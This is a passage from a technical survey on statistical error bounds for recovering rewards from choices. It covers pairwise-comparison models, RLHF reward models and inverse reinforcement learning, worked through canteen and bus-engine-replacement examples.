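For rewards with a wider range, Chen, Fan and colleagues bound the error in exp(βR(a)), relative to its largest value. The bound is

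C exp(βΔ)√(log A/(AqL)) for the spectral method
C exp(2βΔ)√(log A/(AqL)) for the penalised MLE

and q must be at least a constant times exp(5βΔ)(log A)/A or exp(4βΔ)(log A)/A respectively. Converting to an error in the rewards themselves can cost another factor of exp(βΔ), because the least popular option has the smallest exp(βR(a)) and the bound doesn't control its relative error.

The conditions on q are severe. In the canteen, βΔ = 2 and exp(5βΔ) is about 22,000. Since q can't exceed 1, the spectral guarantee would not apply to menus with fewer than about 276,000 options, even if the constant were only 1. The penalised MLE would need about 31,000. These thresholds reflect the proofs more than how the methods perform. In simulations with 200 options and βΔ at most 0.7, the spectral method and the MLE had very similar sup-norm errors, which were not much larger than their average errors.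 Chen, Fan and colleagues leave open the question of the best dependence on the range.

Gao and colleagues give something an observer can calculate. Writing p(a,b) for the probability that a beats b, and p̂(a,b) for the observed share, they show that on random graphs the MLE's error for option a is approximately

(1/β) Σ_b [p̂(a,b) − p(a,b)] / Σ_b p(a,b)(1 − p(a,b))

where the sums run over a's opponents. Its standard error is therefore 1/(β√(L Σ_b p(a,b)(1 − p(a,b)))). If each of 200 similar options meets 20 opponents ten times each and β = 1, this is 0.14. Treating the errors as normal and applying the union bound puts all 200 within about 0.52 with 95% probability. The approximation holds for large menus with a fixed reward range, so this is an estimate and not a guarantee.

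The MLE and the spectral method have the same error rate, but Gao and colleagues use the same expansion to prove that only the MLE attains the smallest possible constant for the total squared error.

### Why the largest error is harder to bound

On a random graph, the squared errors of all A options, multiplied by β², add up to at most C/(qL). This bound alone would allow a single option to have nearly all the error, which would exceed the sup-norm rate by a factor of √(A/log A), or about six for 200 options. A proof of the sup-norm rate therefore has to show that the error is spread evenly across the options.

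There is good reason to expect that it does. Each option's error is roughly the noise in its own comparisons plus a weighted average of the errors of the options it was compared with. The noise is a sum of independent terms, so a concentration inequality bounds it, and averaging over many options smooths out their errors. But the two parts are not independent. The results of curry's comparisons also affect the estimates for every dish it was compared with, and an unlucky run of results could in principle push all these errors in the same direction.

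The leave-one-out argument avoids this problem by defining a second set of estimates for each option. For curry, this set comes from replacing the results of all curry's comparisons with their true probabilities and estimating all the rewards again. This is possible only in a proof, because the observer doesn't know the true probabilities. Curry's actual results are independent of the new estimates, so a concentration inequality applies to them as if the opponents' estimates were fixed numbers. The new estimates are also close to the real ones, because only a small part of the data has changed. Adding the bounds from these two steps gives a bound on curry's error, and the union bound extends the result to every option.

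Li and colleagues apply the argument to an imaginary run of gradient descent that starts from the true rewards, and show that the errors stay evenly spread until the run reaches the estimate. Gao and colleagues had to leave out two options at a time to get the more precise expansion.

### Rewards that depend on features

With thousands of options, it is often more practical to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(a) = w·φ(a), and estimate the weights. Comparisons between some options then provide information about others.

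When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the comparison graph no longer has to be connected. Suppose dishes are either hot or cold and either spicy or mild, and the reward is w₁ for being hot plus w₂ for being spicy. Comparing a hot, spicy dish with a cold, mild one reveals w₁ + w₂, and comparing a hot, mild dish with a cold, spicy one reveals w₁ − w₂. The two comparisons have no dish in common, but together they determine both weights and therefore all four rewards. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) gives an example with this structure and a general rank condition for when the weights can be recovered. If the features don't add up as assumed, for example because the agent likes spice only in hot food, the answer will be wrong however many comparisons the observer collects.

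Li and Xu study the ordinary MLE, without a penalty or any limit on the weights, for a fixed list of pairs chosen by the observer. Let k be the number of free weights, n the total number of comparisons and B = exp(βΔ_E). Their coherence μ measures how unevenly the comparisons cover the features. It equals 1 for a perfectly balanced design, and increases if only a few comparisons bear on some combination of features. If n is at least a constant times Bʳμk^1.5 log³A with r = 3, then with high probability the MLE exists, is unique, and has an error of at most

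(C/β) [√(Bμk log A / n) + Bμk^1.5/n]

for the reward gap in every compared pair. They also prove that no estimator can beat (1/β)√(μk/n) for all reward functions once n is large enough. The first term of the upper bound matches this except for B and the logarithm. The second term comes from bias, and guaranteeing that it is no larger takes a number of comparisons that grows as k² instead of k^1.5.

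This sup-norm guarantee covers only the compared pairs. To bound the error in the gap between two options that weren't compared, the observer has to write their feature difference as a linear combination of the compared differences. The error can then be as large as the original bound times the sum of the absolute coefficients. With 100 options, ten weights, a balanced design and βΔ_E = 2, the guarantee requires about 1.2 million comparisons if the unspecified constant is 1.

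### Reward models trained on human comparisons

The most prominent use of the Bradley-Terry-Luce model today is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer asks people to compare pairs of answers from a language model, fits a reward model to their choices by maximum likelihood, and trains the language model to produce answers that score well. There are too many possible answers to estimate each reward separately, so theoretical work usually assumes that the reward is a function of features. It also sets the rationality parameter to 1 and uses the letter β for something else.

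Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved an early finite-sample bound for linear rewards in 2023, using an MLE restricted to a bounded set of weights. In Li and Xu's version, which ignores constants and logarithms, the mean squared error in the reward gaps of the compared pairs is at most Bk/n. This mean weights each pair by p(1 − p), so lopsided comparisons count for little. Without that weighting, the bound grows by another factor of B, to exp(2Δ_E)k/n. Both bounds limit an average error, not the sup-norm error.

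Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, explain the exponential with a single approximation:

error in the reward gap ≈ error in the preference probability / p(1 − p)

When one answer nearly always wins, p(1 − p) is close to zero, and the reward gap is as hard to measure as the reward of a rarely chosen dish. Such lopsided comparisons are common, for instance when a question has only one correct answer.

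Their algorithm, SE-POPO, avoids the exponential by changing which answers people compare. Earlier methods often compared the current model's answers with the original model's. Once the current model wins nearly every time, these comparisons provide little information about how to improve it. SE-POPO runs in about R_max stages, where R_max is the range of rewards. Each stage compares new answers with those of a fixed opponent, and the model trained in that stage becomes the next opponent. This is similar to the ladder of dishes, except that the algorithm finds the intermediate steps during training. The proof uses the fact that if an answer's reward exceeds the opponent's by at most 1, its shortfall in reward from the best answer is at most 20R_max times its shortfall in win rate.

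The resulting number of comparisons is of order

k R_max⁷ log(M/δ) / ε²

where M is the number of candidate reward functions and ε is how far the final model's average reward may fall below the best possible. The proof assumes that one of the candidates is correct and that preference probabilities are linear in known features. The seventh power is a high price. It exceeds exp(R_max) for any range between about 1.2 and 21, although earlier guarantees can contain larger exponentials. In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, SE-POPO reached a win rate of 73.3% on held-out prompts, against 72.4% for a standard method without deliberate exploration. Another reward model stood in for the human judges.

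ε measures regret, the reward lost by acting on what the algorithm has learned, and not the error in the rewards. An algorithm can have low regret while knowing almost nothing about how bad the bad answers are, because it only has to avoid them. So SE-POPO doesn't provide a sup-norm guarantee for a reward model.

More recent work doesn't fill this gap. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show that regret can grow only logarithmically with the number of rounds when training penalises departures from the original model. But they count the penalty as part of the objective, and they assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so their result doesn't address rewards with a wide range.

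Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do bound the reward error. Their bound holds for every prompt and every pair of answers at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

error in the reward gap ≤ (C/σ′(S)) · W · √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ)

Here ψ is the difference between the two answers' features, and V is the sum of ψψᵀ over past comparisons, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The square root is therefore small for pairs that resemble earlier ones and large for unfamiliar pairs. W grows slowly with the amount of data, and S bounds the size of the reward gaps. The factor 1/σ′(S) grows exponentially with S, from about 9.5 at S = 2 to about 3,000 at S = 8. The paper's regret bound, which concerns win rates, also contains an exponential factor.

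Zhang and colleagues also tested the choice of opponent. After three rounds of training on comparisons between two answers from the current model, the win rate was 92.5% and the average reward was 0.21. When one of the answers came from the original model, the win rate was almost the same (91.7%), but the average reward was −2.63. So a high win rate against a weak opponent is poor evidence of a high reward, as the approximation for lopsided contests predicts.

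A regret bound is enough for a developer who only wants a better language model, but one who plans to reuse the reward model, perhaps to score answers from a different system, needs to know the reward error. In that case, the exponential factor depends on which answers people compare. Li and Xu's bound contains only the reward gaps within compared pairs, so a chain of comparisons between answers with similar rewards can keep the factor small, provided that the rewards are linear in the chosen features.

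## Sequential decisions: from action frequencies to rewards

In a Markov decision process, the observer can still count actions, but then has to separate the immediate reward from the value of future rewards.

A small version of Rust's bus-engine problem shows the difficulty. Each month, a manager checks an engine, finds it sound or worn, and either keeps or replaces it. A sound engine that the manager keeps is worn by the next month with probability 0.2. A worn engine stays worn until the manager replaces it, and replacing always gives a sound engine next month. Replacing costs the same in both states. If we measure rewards relative to that cost, replacing has a reward of 0. Keeping has a reward of 2 for a sound engine and 1 for a worn one. The manager is soft-optimal, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. Solving the soft Bellman equation gives the manager's policy:

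| State | Long-run value V | Keeps | Replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 19.21 | 85.4% | 14.6% |
| Worn | 17.90 | 45.4% | 54.6% |

### Counting actions in each state

Let N(s) be the number of visits to state s, and N(s,a) the number of those visits on which the agent took action a. The frequency estimator for the policy is

π̂(a|s) = N(s,a)/N(s)

As long as the policy doesn't change, each state is like a separate menu. The choices on successive visits to a state s are independent draws from π(·|s), so the error bounds for a single menu apply to each state, with the number of visits N(s) in place of n. N(s) is random, but the observer can avoid this problem by using only the first m visits to each state, with m fixed in advance.

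The observer needs data on every action in every state. Cao and colleagues point out that a soft-optimal agent eventually provides this if every state can be reached from every other, because the agent takes every action with positive probability. But this can take a very long time. If the only way into a state is to take an action that has a 10% probability five times in a row, the agent gets there on about one attempt in 100,000.

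Even perfect knowledge of the policy gives only differences between actions in the same state. For a soft-optimal agent, λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), so

λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

Keeping a worn engine has a reward 1 higher than replacing it, but the manager often replaces it because having a sound engine next month is worth 1.32 more than having a worn one. The log ratio of the frequencies of keeping and replacing, log(0.454/0.546) = −0.18, combines the two, since 1 − 0.9 × 1.32 is about −0.18. An observer who took this log ratio for the difference in reward would wrongly conclude that replacing a worn engine is slightly better than keeping it.

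### One free number per state

Cao and colleagues describe exactly what the policy leaves open. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward function makes that policy soft-optimal and v its value function:

R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

If v is the agent's real value function, this is just the definition of Q rearranged. To see that any other v works too, put the formula into the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation for the value of s:

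λ log Σ_a exp([R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)]/λ)
= λ log Σ_a π(a|s) exp(v(s)/λ)
= v(s)

The last step holds because the probabilities sum to 1. So v solves the soft Bellman equation for this reward, and that equation has only one solution.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With S states and A actions there are SA unknown rewards, but the probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy gives only S(A − 1) independent numbers. This leaves S numbers undetermined, one per state. The canteen example had one state, and its undetermined number was the constant that the observer removed by normalising.

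With several states, the choice of v matters much more. Setting v = 0 for the bus engine gives R(s,a) = log π(a|s), which is −0.16 for keeping a sound engine, −1.92 for replacing it, −0.79 for keeping a worn one and −0.61 for replacing it. These rewards fit the manager's behaviour as well as the true ones do, but they give a different prediction if the company is about to close and the manager makes one last decision with no future to consider. The manager would then replace a worn engine 26.9% of the time under the true rewards, while the prediction with v = 0 is still 54.6%.

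### Using an action with a known reward

Economists usually fix v by assuming that they know the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. In Rust's study, Kang explains, the anchor is replacing the engine, because the model takes the price of a new engine as given. If the anchor action a₀ has a reward of zero in every state, the formula for R becomes an equation for V alone:

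V(s) = −λ log π(a₀|s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a₀) V(s′)

This has the same form as the equation for the value of always taking a₀, with −λ log π(a₀|s) as the reward, so it has a unique solution. For the sound engine, the equation is V = 1.921 + 0.9V, which gives V = 19.21. For the worn engine, V = 0.605 + 0.9 × 19.21 = 17.90. Substituting these values into the formula for R gives a reward of 2 for keeping the sound engine and 1 for keeping the worn one.

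The anchor is a special case of a more general condition. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that it is enough to know a weighted average of the rewards in each state, with fixed weights. Using an anchor action means giving that action all the weight. Another option is to use equal weights and set the average to zero, so that each state's rewards sum to zero. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists both among the standard normalisations.

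These conditions are called normalisations, but they can change the estimated differences between rewards. Making the rewards sum to zero didn't change any difference between dishes in the canteen, but doing the same in each state of the bus problem gives an estimated advantage of keeping a worn engine of 0.30 instead of 1. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) notes that the choice of anchor and its reward doesn't affect the optimal policy, so an arbitrary choice is fine for someone who only wants a reward that explains the behaviour. To predict behaviour in a different environment, the condition needs to be true.

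### From policy error to reward error

Suppose the observer knows the transition probabilities and an anchor action with a reward of zero in every state. Let e be the largest error in the logarithm of any action probability:

e = max_{s,a} |log π̂(a|s) − log π(a|s)|

The observer solves the equation for V with π̂ in place of π. Subtracting the true equation from the estimated one gives

V̂(s) − V(s) = −λ[log π̂(a₀|s) − log π(a₀|s)] + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a₀) [V̂(s′) − V(s′)]

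The first term is at most λe in size. The sum is an average of value errors, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Therefore ‖V̂ − V‖∞ ≤ λe + γ‖V̂ − V‖∞, which rearranges to

‖V̂ − V‖∞ ≤ λe/(1 − γ)

Now subtract the two formulas for the reward:

R̂(s,a) − R(s,a) = λ[log π̂(a|s) − log π(a|s)] + [V̂(s) − V(s)] − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) [V̂(s′) − V(s′)]

The three terms are at most λe, λe/(1 − γ) and γλe/(1 − γ) in size. Adding them up gives

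‖R̂ − R‖∞ ≤ λe + (1 + γ)λe/(1 − γ) = 2λe/(1 − γ)

The multiplier is 20 for γ = 0.9 and 200 for γ = 0.99. The bound is essentially the best possible for some environments. If the anchor action is to stay put, any error in the estimate of how often the agent stays in a state recurs at every future step, so the error in that state's value is 1/(1 − γ) times as large. An action that leads from a state whose value is too high to one whose value is too low combines both errors.

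Sampling error matters much less in the bus engine example. Suppose the observer sees the manager replace a sound engine in 155 of 1,000 months and a worn engine in 156 of 300 months.

| | Estimate | Truth | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces a sound engine | 15.5% | 14.6% | 0.057 in the logarithm |
| Replaces a worn engine | 52.0% | 54.6% | −0.049 in the logarithm |
| Value of a sound engine | 18.64 | 19.21 | −0.57 |
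| Value of a worn engine | 17.43 | 17.90 | −0.46 |
| Reward for keeping a sound engine | 1.914 | 2 | −0.086 |
| Reward for keeping a worn engine | 1.009 | 1 | 0.009 |

The largest logarithmic error is 0.057, so the bound on the sup-norm reward error is 1.14, while the actual error is 0.086. The estimated values of the two states are both about half a unit too low. Their errors are nearly equal because replacing the engine leads to a sound engine from either state. The reward depends on v(s) minus a discounted average of v(s′), so most of the shared error cancels.

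The observer can work out this cancellation in advance. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that once the observer has fixed a weighted average of the rewards in each state, the reward is a linear function of log π plus a known constant. The matrix of this function depends only on γ, the transition probabilities and the weights. Its norm is at most 2/(1 − γ), so the same bound holds for all such normalisations and not just for anchors. For a particular environment, the exact multiplier is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the matrix. For the bus engine, the row for keeping a sound engine gives

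error in R = (error in log π for keeping a sound engine) − 1.18 × (error for replacing a sound engine) + 0.18 × (error for replacing a worn engine)

The multiplier is therefore 1 + 1.18 + 0.18 = 2.36 instead of 20, and the bound falls from 1.14 to 0.13.

### How many visits

To guarantee a sup-norm error of η, the observer needs e to be at most η(1 − γ)/(2λ). Applying Chernoff's bound to every action in every state, as for a single menu, gives

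N(s) ≥ 48λ² ln(2SA/δ) / (η²(1 − γ)²π_min)

visits to each state, where π_min is the smallest probability of any action in any state and η(1 − γ) is at most 2λ. With λ = 1/β, this is the canteen formula with SA in place of A and an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ)².

For the bus engine with η = 0.5 and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 666,000 visits to each state. The exact multiplier of 2.36 reduces this to 9,300. The engine is worn in only 24% of months, so observing the worn state 9,300 times would take about 39,000 months of records, or ten years of data on 325 buses. The large-sample normal approximation, applied to each reward separately, requires only about 215 months and, as with the canteen, is the better guide for planning.

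### When the transitions are estimated too

Usually the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities from the same records. For each state and action, add up the absolute errors in the estimated probabilities of all the next states, and let τ be the largest of these totals. Let D be the difference between the highest and lowest value of any state. Replacing P with its estimate P̂ adds a term to each step of the derivation:

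γ |Σ_s′ [P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)] V(s′)| ≤ γτD/2

Only the spread of V matters here, because the errors in the probabilities sum to zero. The value error is now at most (λe + γτD/2)/(1 − γ), and the same steps as before give

‖R̂ − R‖∞ ≤ (2λe + γτD)/(1 − γ)

The argument also works with V̂ in place of V in the extra term, so the observer can use the spread of the estimated values. Without estimates, the only available upper bound on D is (the range of the rewards + λ log A) / (1 − γ). For the bus engine, this bound is 27, although the true spread is 1.32.

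Suppose the observer estimates the chance that a sound engine wears out as 0.22 instead of 0.20. Then τ = 0.04, the estimated values differ by 1.21, and the extra term is 0.44. The actual effect is again much smaller, raising the estimated reward for keeping a sound engine by only 0.02. Rare actions again cause the most trouble, because the observer sees few examples of where they lead.

### Agents who are Boltzmann in the ordinary Q-function

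If the agent chooses in proportion to exp(βQ*(s,a)), the Bellman equation gives the reward directly:

R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) max_a′ Q*(s′,a′)

Changing every Q-value by at most ε changes each maximum by at most ε, so the reward error is at most (1 + γ)ε. To get Q* from the policy, the observer needs the normalising constant of each state:

Q*(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + (1/β) log Σ_b exp(βQ*(s,b))

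If the observer knows the last term, the error in Q* is e/β and the reward error is at most (1 + γ)e/β. The bound has no factor of 1/(1 − γ) because the observer already knows roughly each state's long-run value, which is a strong assumption when the agent's rewards are unknown. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid part of the problem by bounding the error in Q* instead of R. They also weight each state's error by the square root of its share of the visits, so errors in rarely visited states contribute little.

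An observer with an anchor action doesn't need the constants. The most frequent action in a state is also the one with the highest Q-value, so

R(s,a) = λ log(π(a|s)/max_b π(b|s)) + V(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

where V(s) is now the ordinary maximum of Q*(s,·). This is the soft-optimal formula with a ratio of probabilities in place of π(a|s). The logarithm of the ratio can be wrong by 2e, so the same derivation gives a bound of 4λe/(1 − γ).

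The observer still has to choose the right formula. The formula above gives rewards of 2.08 for keeping a sound engine and 1.40 for keeping a worn one, even with the bus manager's exact probabilities. The true rewards are 2 and 1.

### Watching the same rewards in different circumstances

If the observer doesn't know any reward in advance, a second agent can help. Cao and colleagues consider two soft-optimal agents who have the same rewards but different discount factors or different transition probabilities. Each agent's policy gives a formula for the same R(s,a), so the two formulas must be equal:

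λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ_s′ P₁(s′|s,a) v₁(s′) = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ_s′ P₂(s′|s,a) v₂(s′)

This is a system of SA linear equations with 2S unknowns. If the two decision problems differ enough, it determines the reward up to one constant for the whole problem.

Suppose a second bus manager has the same rewards but is about to retire and ignores the future, so γ₂ = 0. This manager replaces 11.9% of sound engines and 26.9% of worn ones. The log-odds of keeping an engine then equal the difference in reward between keeping and replacing it, which is 2 for sound engines and 1 for worn ones. The first manager's log-odds for a worn engine were −0.18, which is 1.18 lower. That gap must equal 0.9 times the difference in value between a sound and a worn engine, so the difference is 1.32. For sound engines, the gap is 2 − 1.76 = 0.24 and must equal 0.18 times the difference, which gives the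 same figure up to rounding. The observer can then calculate that replacing has the same reward in both states, which the anchor method had to assume.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a computable test of whether two environments or discount factors differ enough. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix of the linear system has rank 2S − 1, where S is the number of states. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. Two discount factors in one environment are enough if, for every non-constant function of the state, the expected next value depends on the action in at least one state. The bus engine meets this condition because keeping and replacing lead to different chances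 of a worn engine.

Cao and colleagues warn that even a system that passes the rank test must also be well conditioned, so that small errors in the policies don't become large errors in the solution. For the bus managers, solving for the difference in value means dividing by γ₁ − γ₂. If the second manager's discount factor were 0.85 instead of 0, the divisor would be 0.05 instead of 0.9, and the worst-case error would be at least 18 times as large. Errors in the estimated transitions can also make an unsolvable system appear solvable. Rolland and colleagues prove that the true system is solvable if the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds ε√(2A) times the larger discount factor, where ε bounds the error in each action's transition matrix.

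Some rewards cannot be recovered however many agents the observer watches. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any problem with an exogenous variable, one that evolves independently of the actions and of everything else in the state. If rain costs the bus company money whatever the manager does, the manager's choices contain no information about how much. The observer may still be able to predict behaviour without knowing the reward. In a simulated grid with random wind, data from agents in four wind conditions were enough to predict optimal behaviour under any other wind distribution, although the reward was still ambiguous. In a model of a firm's investment with 400 states, the rank was 552, below the required 799, yet data from two levels of economic volatility were enough to predict behaviour at a third, much higher level. When Rolland and colleagues also assumed that the reward was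 a weighted sum of three known features, they could recover it exactly.

Observing one agent can sometimes be enough, instead of two. Cao and colleagues show that an agent's changing behaviour near the end of a problem can reveal the reward up to a constant if the problem ends on a known date with a known final reward, the rewards don't change over time, and the transitions are varied enough. The bus manager in the last month before the company closes behaves exactly like the manager about to retire. The observer has to estimate a separate policy for each step, and therefore needs many complete records.

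### Assuming that the rewards are simple

When rewards can change over time, the policy leaves one number per state undetermined at every step. Shehab and colleagues resolve this by looking for the reward function that fits the policy and changes least often. Their algorithm works backwards from the final step, extending the current interval as long as a single reward function can explain the policy across the whole interval. When none can, it starts a new interval. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes, although that number can be too low when the policy is estimated.

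Shehab and colleagues also try assuming that the rewards at every time step are mixtures of a few unknown features, so that a table of the rewards with one column per time step has low rank. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so they minimise the sum of the table's singular values. They tested the method by learning rewards from an exact policy in one grid and predicting behaviour in another with some paths blocked. The predictions had an average log-likelihood of −1.252, against −1.250 for the true rewards and −1.324 for a standard maximum-entropy method that assumed constant rewards. These assumptions pick one reward function from the compatible set, and it is the right one only if the agent's rewards are simple in the assumed way.

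Tran and colleagues also use low rank, but to relax the coverage requirement. They observe many agents with different rewards in one environment, and assume that the agents' log-odds are mixtures of a few shared patterns. An agent can then skip a state, provided that the agents who do visit it are varied enough to reveal all the patterns. In simulations with 128 agents and 500 decisions each, the estimated rewards in states that an agent had never visited had a correlation of 0.78 with the true rewards in a recommendation task, compared with 0.18 when a similar method treated each agent separately. In a driving task, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.74. The method doesn't determine v, so the observer still has to know an average reward in each state.

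### Averaging over the compatible rewards

Lazzati and Metelli consider an observer who has one agent, one environment and no further information. They take all compatible rewards for which the agent's value function and the advantages Q − V stay within fixed limits, and use the average, or centroid, of that set. Since v(s) can be anything between −C and C, its average is zero. For a soft-optimal agent, the centroid is therefore, up to scale,

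R_c(s,a) = log π(a|s)

For an agent who is Boltzmann in Q*, it is log(π(a|s)/max_b π(b|s)).

Their estimator replaces π with observed frequencies, after raising any frequency below a chosen threshold π′ to π′ so that the logarithm stays finite. To keep the data independent, it counts only the first visit to each state in each trajectory. If π′ is no larger than the true π_min, then for a soft-optimal agent

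N ≥ 16 ln²(4SA/δ) / (p ε² π′)

trajectories are enough for a sup-norm error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Here p is the smallest probability that a trajectory visits any given state. For an agent who is Boltzmann in Q*, 33 replaces 16 and 8SA replaces 4SA. For the bus engine, with ε = 0.5, δ = 0.05, π′ = 0.146 and year-long records that start with a sound engine, this comes to about 16,700 records.

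The bound has no factor of 1/(1 − γ) because it measures the distance to the centroid rather than to the agent's own reward. The centroid of the bus problem is the reward function with v = 0, which gave the wrong prediction for the company's last month. Lazzati and Metelli prove that planning with the centroid produces a policy that is optimal for the agent's true reward in the original environment. In a new environment, the policy tends to repeat the agent's old actions. One of their simulations reversed the effect of every arrow on a grid, and the resulting policy still favoured the arrows the agent had used before.

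## Large state spaces: comparing the estimators

The visit counts for the bus engine assume that the observer sees every state many times. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* calls a method scalable only if it can handle at least 20¹⁰ states, about ten trillion, and visiting each state once would take that many decisions. If the state includes a continuous quantity such as mileage, the observer may never see the same state twice. After one visit, the observed frequency of each action is 0 or 1, so the frequency estimator gives infinite rewards.

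Suppose the bus manager who is about to retire, and therefore ignores the future, sees each engine's exact mileage z, in units of 100,000 miles. Replacing an engine has a reward of 0, and keeping it has a reward of w₁ + w₂z, with true weights w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. The recorded engines have mileages spread evenly between 0 and 100,000, and β = 1. Counting doesn't work here because no two engines have the same mileage. But the observer only has to estimate w₁ and w₂, and every decision provides some evidence about both.

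The observer has replaced a table of rewards with a class of reward functions, and the number of samples now depends on the size of the class. To see why, take a list of M candidate reward functions, one of them correct, and pick the one under which the recorded trajectories were most probable. Write P for the true distribution over trajectories and P′ for the distribution under a wrong candidate. The squared Hellinger distance between them is

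h² = Σ (√P − √P′)²

summed over all possible trajectories, and it lies between 0 and 2. For one recorded trajectory, the expected value of √(P′/P) is at most 1 − h²/2. Markov's inequality then says that the wrong candidate makes n independent trajectories at least as probable as the correct one does with probability at most (1 − h²/2)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−nh²/2). Applying the union bound to the whole list, with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen candidate satisfies

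h² ≤ 2 ln(M/δ)/n

With a million candidates, 1,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, h² is at most 0.034. The number of states doesn't appear in the bound. For a continuous class, M becomes the covering number, which is the smallest number of candidates such that every member of the class is close to at least one. With k adjustable weights, the logarithm of the covering number is roughly k times a logarithmic factor.

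However, Hellinger distance compares behaviour. Two reward functions can differ greatly in a state the agent almost never reaches and still produce nearly the same trajectories.

### Maximum likelihood and min-max estimation

Maximum likelihood over soft-optimal policies is Rust's approach in modern terms. The observer minimises the average over recorded trajectories of

−Σ_t log π_R(a_t|s_t)

where π_R is the soft-optimal policy for a candidate reward R. Each new candidate requires solving the soft Bellman equation again, so the observer needs the transition probabilities.

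Min-max estimation, which includes maximum causal entropy IRL, instead looks for the reward function under which the recorded behaviour falls least short of the best possible. Let J(R) be the highest total of expected reward plus λ times entropy that any policy can achieve. The observer minimises

J(R) − (average total reward of the recorded trajectories under R)

This also requires the transition probabilities, or at least a simulator. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the derivative is zero when the soft-optimal policy produces the same average feature totals as the recordings.

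Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the two methods have the same answer when data are unlimited. They study problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. For any single trajectory,

J(R) − Σ_t R(s_t,a_t) + luck = −λ Σ_t log π_R(a_t|s_t)

The luck term measures how much better or worse the states in a trajectory turned out than the agent could expect. It is the sum of V(s_{t+1}) minus its average given s_t and a_t, plus the starting state's value minus its average. The luck term averages to zero over trajectories under any policy, so as the number of trajectories grows, the two losses differ only by the factor λ. If the starting state and all transitions are deterministic, the luck term is always zero and the methods agree on every dataset.

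In a finite sample with random transitions, the luck term doesn't vanish, and it often makes the likelihood loss non-convex. The min-max loss is always convex, so moving downhill leads to the best answer. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two steps, two states, two unknown rewards and one recorded trajectory. The likelihood loss is 1.29 when the rewards are 2 and 4, and 1.48 when they are −4 and 2. At the midpoint it is 1.64, higher than at either end, which is impossible for a convex loss.

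Min-max estimation is convex but less statistically efficient than maximum likelihood. In the mileage example, the expected squared error in large samples, in the norm defined below, is about 2/n for maximum likelihood and about 6.6/n for min-max estimation. The min-max error is larger because the method compares the recorded averages with averages over all possible mileages, so chance variation in which engines arrived affects its estimate of the manager's reward function. Using the recorded mileages as the starting distribution fixes this by making the two methods identical. Randomness in later transitions is harder to deal with. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm is both statistically optimal and fast to compute in that case, even for small tables.

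Their main theorem is for min-max estimation with linear rewards. Let w be the true weights, and let G be the matrix of second derivatives of J with respect to the weights. The theorem measures error by (ŵ − w)ᵀG(ŵ − w), written ‖ŵ − w‖²_G, so an error counts for more in directions where it changes behaviour more. For n trajectories, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖ŵ − w‖²_G ≤ C [d ln(1/δ)/n + F² ln²(1/δ)/(g_min n²)]

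where F bounds the length of a trajectory's feature total, g_min is the smallest eigenvalue of G, and C is a constant. The effective dimension d equals k/β if the model is correct and nothing in the environment is random, and can be larger otherwise. The bound applies once n exceeds a threshold that grows as g_min shrinks.

Earlier IRL results had slower rates for the excess loss, of order 1/√n. But the 1/n rate is for squared error, so halving the error in the weights still takes four times as many trajectories. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that no estimator can do better than order k/(βn), even if it is given the approximate weights. This lower bound matches the upper bound up to logarithms when the environment is deterministic and the model is correct. Its constant is only about 1/7,000, so the two bounds agree on the rate but don't establish how many trajectories to collect.

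If no reward in the class explains the agent's behaviour exactly, the min-max estimate converges to the weights whose soft-optimal policy has the smallest relative entropy from that behaviour. The corresponding guarantee for maximum likelihood holds at every sample size, and its general form doesn't require linear rewards. But when the model is wrong, the guarantee requires a bound on the ratio of any trajectory's probability under the agent's policy to its probability under the best model, and that ratio may be infinite.

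### Estimating the policy first

Rust's method is impractical in large state spaces because it solves the decision problem for every candidate reward. In 1993, Hotz and Miller observed that the differences between Q-values can be calculated from the logarithms of the choice probabilities. An observer can therefore estimate the choice and transition probabilities first, then the rewards, without repeatedly solving for the optimal policy. According to *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, their method usually calculates future values by simulation, which takes a lot of computation in large problems. Simulation is sometimes unnecessary when an action resets the state, as replacing an engine does. In 2012, Su and Judd avoided both repeated solving and simulation by treating the Bellman equation as a constraint in one large optimisation. The errors of all three methods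 shrink as 1/√N for N observations, but none of the methods scales to very large state spaces.

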